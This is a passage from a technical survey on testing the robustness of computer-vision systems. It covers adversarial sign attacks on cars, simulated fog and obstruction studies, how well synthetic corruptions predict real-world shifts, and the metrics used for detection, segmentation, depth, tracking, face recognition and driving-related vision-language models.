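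chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the moments were independent, an attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten moments would hide the sign from the car only 35% of the time. A false sign that deceives the detector 10% of the time at each moment would appear to the car in 65% of approaches. Successive video frames look alike, so the moments aren't independent, and the gap between the per-moment and overall rates is usually smaller. But Wang and colleagues report that some attacks that succeed about 50 to 90% of the time by the older measures succeed 6.6% of the time or less when the measure accounts for the car's memory, even if the attacker can see the whole model.

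A score for the detector alone can therefore greatly overstate or understate the car's vulnerability to attack. The same memory that protects against hidden signs also makes a false sign harder to clear. The 6.67% doesn't measure how safe a driver is from attack, because attackers don't pick combinations at random. If an attack works every time on one model, its owners are no safer because attacks failed on the other three. Wang and colleagues don't name the cars, so owners can't tell whether theirs is affected.

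### Two thousand simulated approaches and two real drives

Staging an attack in fog at dusk would take a chamber, a track and a lot of time. In the NIST study *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated such combinations instead and compared the results with a small number of real drives.

In the simulator CARLA, a car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. Five publicly available detectors looked for the sign, each giving a confidence between 0 and 1 that it was there. The researchers averaged the five and required the result to reach 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, and then to stay there. They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

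d = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs about 26 m on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet.

The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. The second added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti and adversarial patches on the sign. Among the weather conditions, fog and low light reduced performance the most. Obstruction could reduce it as much even in clear weather. With an ambulance partly covering the sign on a clear day, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was less than 14 m away.

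In some scenarios the confidence rose and then fell. On a rainy night, with the same ambulance in the way, it reached 0.68 at about 17 m, dropped to 0.55 at 14 m and then recovered. A car that acted on each reading separately might start to brake and then stop braking.

The researchers applied the dry-road stopping distance to every simulated scenario, even those with heavy rain. A car on a wet road could need about twice that distance to stop by their own formula, so the rainy scenarios were easier to pass than they should have been. They also say that CARLA's weather effects are simplified and that its images are clearer at speed than a real camera's. Its fog settings are percentages rather than distances. The simulation is therefore more useful for ranking conditions by difficulty than for setting a limit on when a car may drive.

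In the real drives, a person stood partly in front of a stop sign while a human driver approached it, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. In the slower drive, the detectors found the sign confidently at 28 m, but their average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering at 7 m. In the faster drive, the average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 m and reached 0.75 only at about 13 m.

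Vassilev and colleagues conclude that the drives confirm the simulation's findings, but they do so only for obstruction, because neither drive took place in fog or rain, which had caused major problems in the simulation. There was also no matching drive past an unobstructed sign, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the person caused. Two drives are too few to attribute the difference between them to speed.

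The detectors also lacked the sign memory that Wang and colleagues found in commercial cars. A car with that memory would probably have retained the sign it detected at 28 m, so the lapse at 10 m might not have affected its braking. Memory wouldn't have helped in the faster drive, because the sign hadn't been detected by the point where the car needed to brake.

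## Whether laboratory scores predict performance on real images

Researchers check whether laboratory scores predict performance in use by testing many models on both laboratory tests and real photographs, then seeing whether the same models do well on both. This comparison can mislead because a model that is generally better at recognising objects tends to do better on every test, so the two scores can rise together even if the laboratory test provides no information specific to the conditions in the real photographs.

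### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated general ability from robustness. They asked how much better a model does on shifted data than its accuracy on ordinary data would predict, and called the difference effective robustness:

ρ = a₂ − β(a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, a₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(a₁) is the accuracy that standard models with the same a₁ typically reach on the shifted test set. The researchers found β by fitting a line to the scores of models that had not been deliberately made robust.

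In their example, model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models with A's ordinary score typically reach 69% on the shifted images, and those with B's typically reach 80%, then A's effective robustness is +6 points and B's is −4. But B is right slightly more often on the shifted images, so a buyer has no reason to prefer A.

For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images that a robustness method causes. A method that turned model B into model A would raise effective robustness by ten points but lower accuracy on shifted images by one point, so its relative robustness would be −1 point.

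### What carried over from synthetic tests and attacks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption and several PGD attacks. The natural conditions came from seven test sets of unaltered images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from videos. Developers had used adversarial training, altered training images or a changed design to try to make 86 of the classifiers more robust.

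Models that resisted noise, blur or attacks unusually well had almost no advantage on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. These linear relationships account for about 6% of the variation for corruptions and less than 1% for attacks.

However, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary web photographs, and none of the seven natural test sets was designed to test the effects of weather, so the result doesn't rule out that synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog. The average over all corruptions also hides differences between them. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new datasets better than most other corruptions did, although training on them gave models no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

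Adversarial training improved effective robustness to some natural changes. On two collections of video frames, models were scored on their worst answer among neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the first collection and 4.9 on the second. But for ResNet-50 networks, average relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the loss of general accuracy outweighed the gain in stability. One adversarially trained model gained on both measures on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

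Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the accuracy loss from 8.6 points to 7.5.

### The near-linear relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs far better than any of these robustness scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this relation in more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. With a straight-line fit, ImageNet scores explained 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 scores (R² = 0.996), and scores on older satellite images explained 98.4% of the variation in scores on newer ones.

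The relation is closest to a straight line after both accuracies have gone through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which images of two classes form two round clouds of points. In new conditions, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor α and their width by a factor γ. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary,

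Φ⁻¹(a₂) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(a₁)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy reaches about 72% in the new conditions, so its error rate rises from 20% to about 28%. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy reaches about 95%, so its error rate rises from 1% to about 5%. The error rate can therefore grow by a larger factor for a model with an excellent ordinary score than for one with a mediocre score.

The formula assumes that the direction in which the images shift is unrelated to the classifier. Attacks may behave differently because an attacker chooses the direction after studying the classifier. Two models with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore have very different robust accuracies.

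Scores on familiar data can also be poor predictors under natural changes, such as a new hospital or camera. On the tissue images from WILDS, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at an unfamiliar one. For camera traps, the R² between scores at familiar and new locations was 0.881 among networks first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 among networks trained on the camera-trap photographs alone.

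Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test images can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when wrong labels in the training data are combined with irrelevant image features. A manufacturer can't tell from ordinary test images alone whether this applies to its product.

Comparisons are harder for current models that learn from huge web collections. Effective robustness is a valid basis for comparison only if the ordinary test set resembles every model's training data equally closely. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that a single ordinary test set can mislead when the training data differ, and that several such sets better predict accuracy under distribution shift. But the paper's method requires full knowledge of each model's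 training data, which many developers keep private.

Photographs of real conditions are worth using even if they don't show the conditions of interest. According to *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), accuracy on other shifted datasets predicts shifted accuracy even better than ordinary accuracy does, which is otherwise the best general predictor. Scores on corrupted or attacked images add little. Photographs of real rain may therefore help to predict performance in snow.

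### Synthetic weather compared with real weather

A more direct test for road vehicles compares synthetic weather with real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) scores segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime street scenes. It lists 26 combinations of network design and size, from a 2015 network to several from 2023.

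Each network labelled both Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and real ACDC images of fog, night, rain and snow. The researchers then calculated the correlation between overlap scores on the altered images and those on the real ones.

The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the chance that, of two networks, the one that scores higher on the synthetic test also scores higher on the real one. Picking a network at random would be right 50% of the time. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

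| Synthetic test | Real images | Correlation | Chance of picking the better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

A model's score on synthetic snow predicts its performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. Synthetic fog is a poor predictor of performance in real fog, perhaps because it covers near and far objects alike. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better, possibly because its semi-transparent layer of ice hides detail in a similar way. The brightness corruption is a poor predictor of performance in darkness, which isn't surprising because it imitates changing daylight.

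With only 26 networks, some of these differences may be due to chance. If each network counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Snow is therefore clearly more reliable than fog, but frost's advantage over fog is less certain.

Agnihotri and colleagues' results are too limited to support their conclusion that "we do not need to go into the wild" to photograph shifted conditions. A correlation between synthetic and real scores can't show how much accuracy a network will lose, because it would stay the same if every network's score on real images fell by 30 points. For example, a synthetic test could have ranked HRNet correctly among its competitors without predicting that its score would fall by about 60 points on ACDC's night images.

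Testers could fit a line to both sets of scores and use it to estimate a new network's score on real images from its score on synthetic ones. But they would first have to collect real images to fit the line, and it would hold only for similar conditions. In a figure caption, the researchers limit their conclusion to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models.

Even for comparing networks, the correlation of 0.759 probably overstates how useful synthetic scores would be to a buyer. The 26 networks include old and weak designs that no carmaker would consider today, and these are easy to tell from very good ones. If the synthetic scores of the shortlisted networks vary half as much as those of the 26, with the same scatter around the fitted line, the correlation falls to about 0.50 and the chance of picking the better of two networks falls from 77% to 67%.

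Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before calculating their correlations, while Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, so the two studies measure different things even though their results seem to disagree. Some of the 0.759 correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found may exist only because better networks score higher on all kinds of images. They don't report whether ordinary Cityscapes scores predict the ACDC scores equally well, which is needed to tell how much testing on corrupted images adds.

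The study also used only the third of five severity levels, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger. A tester who relies on a single level could therefore choose a network that does well in moderate fog but badly in slightly thicker fog.

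The synthetic test is still useful in early development. An engineer with twenty versions of a network can use it to discard the weakest with little effort, then test the rest on real images.

### What adversarial training does to accuracy on real images

Adversarial training might help with natural changes as well as attacks, because it teaches a model to ignore misleading details. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of this question, tested 706 adversarially trained models on 23 kinds of shifted data: 15 corruptions and eight collections of real images (four for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models). It measured accuracy on the shifted images with and without an attack.

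The table gives percentages for four CIFAR-10 models from the study. The first and third use adversarial training, and the second and fourth use methods designed for corrupted images. The scores for shifted images weight the corruptions and the real collections equally.

| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Ordinary images under attack | Shifted images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
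| ResNet-18 with PGD training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-18 with PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BDM, the most robust on ordinary images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two ResNet-18 networks have the same basic design, but the one trained for corruptions is almost 16 points more accurate on shifted images without an attack. Under attack, it fails on nearly every image. It is therefore the better choice for a warehouse robot that nobody will attack, but the wrong one for a border gate, which someone might try to fool. A buyer needs to know both the robust accuracies and the accuracies on shifted images to choose correctly for each use.

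Li, Wang and colleagues found no evident relation between CIFAR-10 models' robust accuracy on ordinary images and their plain accuracy on shifted ones. For ImageNet models, the relation was weak. Robust accuracy therefore can't replace testing a model in the conditions where it will be used.

Robust accuracy on ordinary test images predicts robust accuracy on shifted images, often with an R² above 0.9, but improvements are smaller on the shifted images. For ImageNet models tested in synthetic fog, ten extra points of robust accuracy on ordinary images came with only about one extra point in the fog. Extrapolating the fitted lines suggests that even a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would reach only 43% on shifted ones. This estimate is based on existing methods, so a new kind of training could do better.

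The result matters for systems that must handle bad weather and attacks at the same time. For example, a camera at an outdoor border gate may have to recognise a forger in fog, and robust accuracy measured on clear images would overstate how well the camera resists the attack.

Adversarial training reduces the effect of some natural changes, such as noise, and makes accuracy on noisy images easier to predict from ordinary accuracy. For Gaussian and shot noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy explained almost none of the variation in noisy accuracy among standard models, but about 80% among adversarially trained ones. Part of this difference may arise because the earlier results for standard models used rescaled scores.

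More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. The best-known is CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions and can sort pictures into categories that a user describes in words. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, including six versions of CLIP with extra adversarial training. They used three difficult sets of images:

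- ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong;
- photographs of objects with misleading words on or beside them, such as a printed label naming something else;
- generated pictures of animals in odd situations, from text prompts that a search program had refined to cause errors.

The adversarially trained versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most of these tests, although they did about as well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with physical labels. SigLIP2, a newer family of models without this extra training, did best overall. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against small artificial changes doesn't help models handle natural difficulties and may make them perform worse.

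The three sets were built to contain difficult images, so they do not show how often a model will fail in use. ImageNet-A in particular exaggerates differences between models. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate classifiers, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The audit also compares families of models rather than matched pairs, so differences in size and training data may explain some of SigLIP2's advantage. The audit's best evidence is that adversarial training did not make CLIP robust in general.

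Training a vision model to resist attacks may also make it worse at recognising when an object belongs to none of its categories. Models in use will encounter such objects, and ideally they would reject them instead of guessing. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, cites research in which adversarial training made models worse at rejecting them. He recommends testing every model on ordinary, corrupted, attacked and unfamiliar images, because a model can improve on one type while getting worse on another.

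### Ranking models, finding weaknesses and estimating failure rates

Ordinary accuracy is the best single laboratory score for a first ranking of models, provided the models have similar training data. Corruption scores can help where comparisons have shown that they are strongly related to performance on real images, as for snow. Robust accuracy ranks models by their resistance to the attack used in the test and to closely related attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues found that it predicted resistance to larger pixel changes well, but predicted resistance to attacks that slightly bend the image poorly.

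Rankings are least reliable among the best models, the ones a buyer is most likely to consider. Where the relation between scores was already weak, as with noise and fog, it weakened further when the researchers left out the poorer models. A buyer making the final choice between two strong models therefore needs to test them on images from the conditions in which they will be used.

Laboratory tests are better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out, because one failure is enough to justify a closer look. A defence called HAT ranked 22nd for robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but its robust accuracy fell by 46 points when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9 points. That result would give an engineer reason to check the model with a real camera in low light, where sensors produce similar noise. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because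 real darkness or fog may cause problems that the software doesn't imitate.

No laboratory score on its own gives a failure rate. Adversarial tests measure the size of the smallest harmful change, but not how likely that change is. Scher and Trügler (2022) demonstrate this in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, using small tables of measurements instead of images. Suppose a sensor reading has to change by two units before a model's answer changes. An adversarial test would give the same score however much the reading naturally varies. But if natural disturbances in that direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, they will change the answer about 2.3% of the time, compared with about 0.003% if the standard deviation is half a unit.

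Scher and Trügler describe the disturbances likely to occur in use, draw many random examples of them, and count how often the model's answer changes. Their method works only for data with few variables, and an image has many thousands. A tester could apply the same idea to a few physical settings, such as visibility and exposure time, but the estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation and the assumed frequencies of those settings.

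Testers can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy on real images without labelling them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that when models' ordinary and shifted accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other often lie on nearly the same line. A tester can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers, then use the line to estimate accuracy. This could have saved a great deal of labelling for ACDC. But the tester still has to photograph real fog, and the method depends on a linear relation that failed for the unfamiliar hospital.

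Even a good estimate of this kind may be too coarse for judging safety. An error of two percentage points hardly matters when a developer compares classifiers that are right 80% of the time, but if a pedestrian detector is allowed to miss only one person in 10,000, the error is 200 times that limit.

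## Measuring errors in each vision task

Most of the scores discussed so far are for classification, where an answer is either right or wrong. In other tasks, an answer can be partly right. A detector can find a pedestrian but draw the box too far to the left, and a tracker can follow a cyclist for ten seconds and then label her as a new person. How a tester counts such errors can determine which of two models scores higher.

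Most of the formulas below appear in the draft European standard prEN 18281, *Artificial Intelligence — Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

### Classification

A classifier gives each image a category and a confidence between 0 and 1. Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, can be misleading if most of the test images belong to one category. Suppose 950 of 1,000 camera-trap photographs show no animal. A model that labels every photograph "empty" is 95% accurate, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for the two categories, is 50%. CEN-CENELEC require a correction of this kind for unbalanced data.

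The confidence needs its own measure, because a car's software may use it to decide how far to trust the camera. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 foggy images. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 80% of its answers are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 65% and 60% of its answers are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. The number of bins affects the result, so the draft requires testers to state how many they used.

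In unfamiliar conditions, a model's accuracy often falls faster than its confidence, which can't be detected from accuracy scores alone. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

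### Detection

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence. To decide whether a box counts as correct, the tester calculates its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the overlap is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. The detector's box counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 the result counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, because the box doesn't match anyone.

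The same 10-pixel shift would leave no overlap for a distant pedestrian whose box is 10 pixels wide. Small objects are therefore the hardest to locate by this measure, and rain or blur makes their edges harder to find.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision (AP) combines them. The tester goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident and adds up the precision each time recall rises, weighted by the size of the rise:

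AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

The table shows a detector's four boxes for a scene with four pedestrians.

| Box, by confidence | Overlap with a pedestrian | Recall / precision at 0.5 | Recall / precision at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 25% / 100% | 25% / 100% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 50% / 100% | 25% / 50% |
| 3 | 0 (a litter bin) | 50% / 67% | 25% / 33% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 75% / 75% | 50% / 50% |

The same boxes have an average precision of 69% at the lower threshold and 38% at the higher one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all categories, and in some benchmarks over several overlap thresholds too.

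The threshold also affects rankings. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition. In one track, teams started with labelled data recorded from cars and had to adapt their detectors to a drone and then to a four-legged robot, without labels for either. The detectors used lidar rather than cameras and drew three-dimensional boxes, but the measure works in the same way. In the final results, the winning team's average precision for cars was 64.17% at an overlap of 0.50 and 25.36% at 0.70. The fourth-placed team scored 58.76% and 30.89% at the same thresholds. The winner would have come fourth if the organisers had ranked teams only on cars at 0.70.

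A loose overlap threshold may be enough for a system that only has to detect that someone is ahead, but a robot that has to squeeze past a parked car needs a strict one. Average precision covers the whole range of confidence scores, but a product acts only on boxes above one cut-off, so the tester should also report the misses and false alarms at that cut-off.

### Segmentation and unknown objects

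A segmentation model labels every pixel, so a tester could simply count the correct ones. But suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels, of which 1,000 show a person and the rest show road. A model that labels everything as road gets 99% of the pixels right. The usual measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), applies the overlap formula to each category and then averages:

IoU for a category = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

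TP is the number of pixels correctly given that label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have had it but didn't. The model above scores 99% for road and 0% for person, so its mean overlap is 49.5%. Mean overlap shows the failure much more clearly than pixel accuracy does, but it still gives large objects more weight. If a nearby adult fills 20,000 pixels and a distant child fills 200, a model that misses the child entirely still scores 99% for "person".

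Segmentation models also have trouble with objects outside their list of categories. An ordinary model has to give every pixel one of its known labels, so it may label a mattress as road. Testers check whether the model's confidence falls on unknown objects. They flag pixels whose confidence is below a cut-off, set so that 95% of the unknown objects' pixels are flagged, and count how many ordinary pixels are flagged by mistake.

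The BRAVO challenge tested all of this together. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes six sets of street images. Two contain real photographs, one of fog, night, rain and snow (ACDC) and the other of streets with unusual objects. The other four contain Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops on the lens, lens flare, inserted objects, or random backgrounds in place of road and pavement. The table compares four networks from one team, all trained for the task on Cityscapes. The decoder is the part of a network that turns its internal features into pixel labels. The index combines accuracy, calibration and the detection of unknown objects.

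| Network and decoder | Mean overlap (%) | Calibration error (%) | Ordinary pixels wrongly flagged (%) | BRAVO index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, simple decoder (the winner) | 76.7 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 giant, simple decoder | 77.6 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 64.5 |
| DeiT III small, simple decoder | 44.9 | 1.7 | 38.6 | 54.1 |

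The two "giant" entries have the same underlying network and nearly the same mean overlap. The one with the more elaborate decoder detected unknown objects much better, but its confidence scores for ordinary objects were less reliable, which lowered its index. DeiT III was the best calibrated of the four and by far the least accurate. Across all submissions, Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the combined scores for ordinary pixels and for unknown objects (R = −0.05), so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

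Even the best result for detecting unknown objects is not good enough to use on its own. With 4.5% of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, a two-megapixel image would contain about 90,000 false detections at the pixel level, and a car that braked for every flagged patch would be stopped most of the time.

The organisers also let teams train on several driving datasets instead of Cityscapes alone. The best index in that track was only 62.6. Teams used different networks, so this doesn't show that the extra data did harm, but the two winners' results suggest that the choice of network mattered more. Scores for ordinary pixels exclude areas hidden by the brightest part of a flare. This is reasonable when comparing models, but it leaves out areas where a pedestrian may be standing.

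### Depth and pose

For depth estimation, the absolute relative error compares each pixel's estimated distance ŷ with the true distance y:

AbsRel = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

An estimate of 12 m for an object 10 m away has a relative error of 0.2, and so does an estimate of 60 m for one 50 m away. CEN-CENELEC recommend relative error where larger errors are tolerable at longer range. The root mean square error, which squares the errors in metres before averaging them and then takes the square root, is 7.2 m for these two estimates, almost entirely because of the distant object.

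Neither measure distinguishes overestimates of distance from underestimates. If an obstacle is 10 m away, a car that estimates 12 m may brake too late, while one that estimates 8 m brakes early, but the relative error is 0.2 in both cases. Wet roads cause dangerous overestimates because a reflection can look like a scene far below the surface. To assess braking, the tester can report overestimates separately, counting only pixels on vehicles and people.

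Pose is the position and orientation of an object, a person's joints or the camera itself. For a moving camera, a common measure is the absolute trajectory error:

ATE = √[(1/N) Σ ‖pᵢ − (R p̂ᵢ + t)‖²]

Here pᵢ is a true position and p̂ᵢ an estimated one. The rotation R and the shift t line up the estimated path with the true one as closely as possible. This alignment removes any constant offset, so a path with the right shape but 5 m too far to the left has an error of zero. Ignoring the offset is acceptable for a robot that maps an unknown building but not for a car that has to stay in its lane.

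Another RoboSense track shows how a ranking can hide errors in objects' estimated direction and speed. Detectors had to work with lidar sensors mounted in new positions on a car. The winner's mean average precision was 78.4%, compared with 76.5% for the runner-up and 60.5% for the organisers' baseline. But the winner's estimates were wrong by an average of 76° in direction and 2.57 m/s in speed, compared with 61° and 0.58 m/s for the runner-up. The runner-up's detector might therefore be safer for a car that has to predict whether a van will pull out.

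Kong and colleagues also report a composite score that takes these errors into account:

NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

The sum covers five types of error: position, size, direction, speed and attributes. The runner-up has the better score, 0.688 to 0.657, although the organisers used this score only to break close ties. Any error above 1 counts as 1, so the score penalises speed errors of 2.57 m/s and 25 m/s equally.

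### Tracking

A tracker gives each object a number that should stay the same from frame to frame. In real traffic, the tracker may lose a cyclist behind a van, give her a new number when she reappears, or swap the numbers of two people whose paths cross. Three common measures penalise these errors differently.

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) subtracts misses, false alarms and changes of identity, as a share of all true appearances:

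MOTA = 1 − (FN + FP + identity changes) / true appearances

Identification F1 (IDF1) matches each real object with at most one track over the whole video. IDTP counts the detections that fit this matching, IDFP the detections that don't, and IDFN the true appearances left without a match:

IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + 0.5 · IDFN + 0.5 · IDFP)

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) is the square root of detection accuracy multiplied by association accuracy:

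HOTA = √(DetA · AssA), where DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

Association accuracy measures how well the whole track containing each correct detection matches the real object's whole path, averaged over all correct detections. The table shows the three measures for simple cases with otherwise perfect boxes.

| What the tracker does | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a cyclist for 100 frames but gives her a new number after frame 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
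| Follows her for 50 frames, then loses her for the other 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Follows two cyclists for 100 frames but swaps their numbers after frame 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

IDF1 penalizes losing the cyclist less than renumbering her. The other two measures penalize losing her more, which is right for a car because a renumbered cyclist is still visible to the braking system. For a shop that counts its customers, IDF1 may be the better choice, since a new number adds a customer who doesn't exist. MOTA barely penalizes a swap of numbers, although a swap could make a car predict that a turning cyclist will go straight on.

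### Face recognition

A face-recognition system declares a match if the similarity score of two faces reaches a threshold. It can therefore make two kinds of error:

false match rate (FMR) = comparisons of different people that match / all comparisons of different people

false non-match rate (FNMR) = comparisons of the same person that don't match / all comparisons of the same person

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much alone. Testers set the threshold to give a chosen false match rate, such as one in 100,000, and report the false non-match rate at that threshold. The threshold has to stay the same when conditions change. For example, poor light at a gate lowers the scores of honest travellers, but if the operator lowers the threshold to shorten the queue, impostors are also more likely to be accepted.

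The false non-match rate leaves out attempts in which the system fails to get a usable picture. If a gate can't capture 3% of faces and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest, it turns away 3 + 0.97 × 2, or about 4.9%, of honest travellers. A vendor could lower its false non-match rate by refusing more of the difficult pictures.

When a system searches a list of N faces, false matches add up:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

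With a false match rate of one in a million and a watch list of 10,000 people, about 1% of innocent passers-by would trigger an alarm. In a station with 100,000 visitors a day, that is about 1,000 false alarms. These estimates treat the comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true because some faces resemble many others. Trials with real travellers, covered in a later section, give better estimates.

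### Vision-language models

When a vision-language model answers multiple-choice questions about an image, its score is the share of correct answers. For open-ended questions, a language model often grades the answer against a list of criteria. Neither score shows whether the model used the image, and a model can easily make a good guess about a driving scene without it.

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark DriveBench to test this. It has 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs about driving. They tested 12 models under 17 conditions: with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption, and with a black image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about what a nearby road user is doing. Each question had three options, so random guessing would give about 33%.

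| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion values | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion values | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion values | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

The seven models scored almost equally well on clean images. On black images, some did worse, which shows that their answers had depended on the picture, while others did as well as before. The second group was helped by the wording of the questions, which included the camera's name and the object's position in the frame. The answers were also predictable. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next move had the answer "going straight". Even after Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions, LLaVA-1.5 got half of them right by answering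 "going ahead" whatever the picture showed.

A steady score in a corruption test is no evidence of robustness if the model scores just as well without the image. Fog, darkness and blur barely lowered most models' scores, while people did clearly worse, so the models would seem more robust than human drivers. A tester can check whether a score depends on the image by subtracting the accuracy with a black image from the accuracy with a real one. The difference is 36.5 points for the larger Qwen2-VL and −0.5 for GPT-4o.

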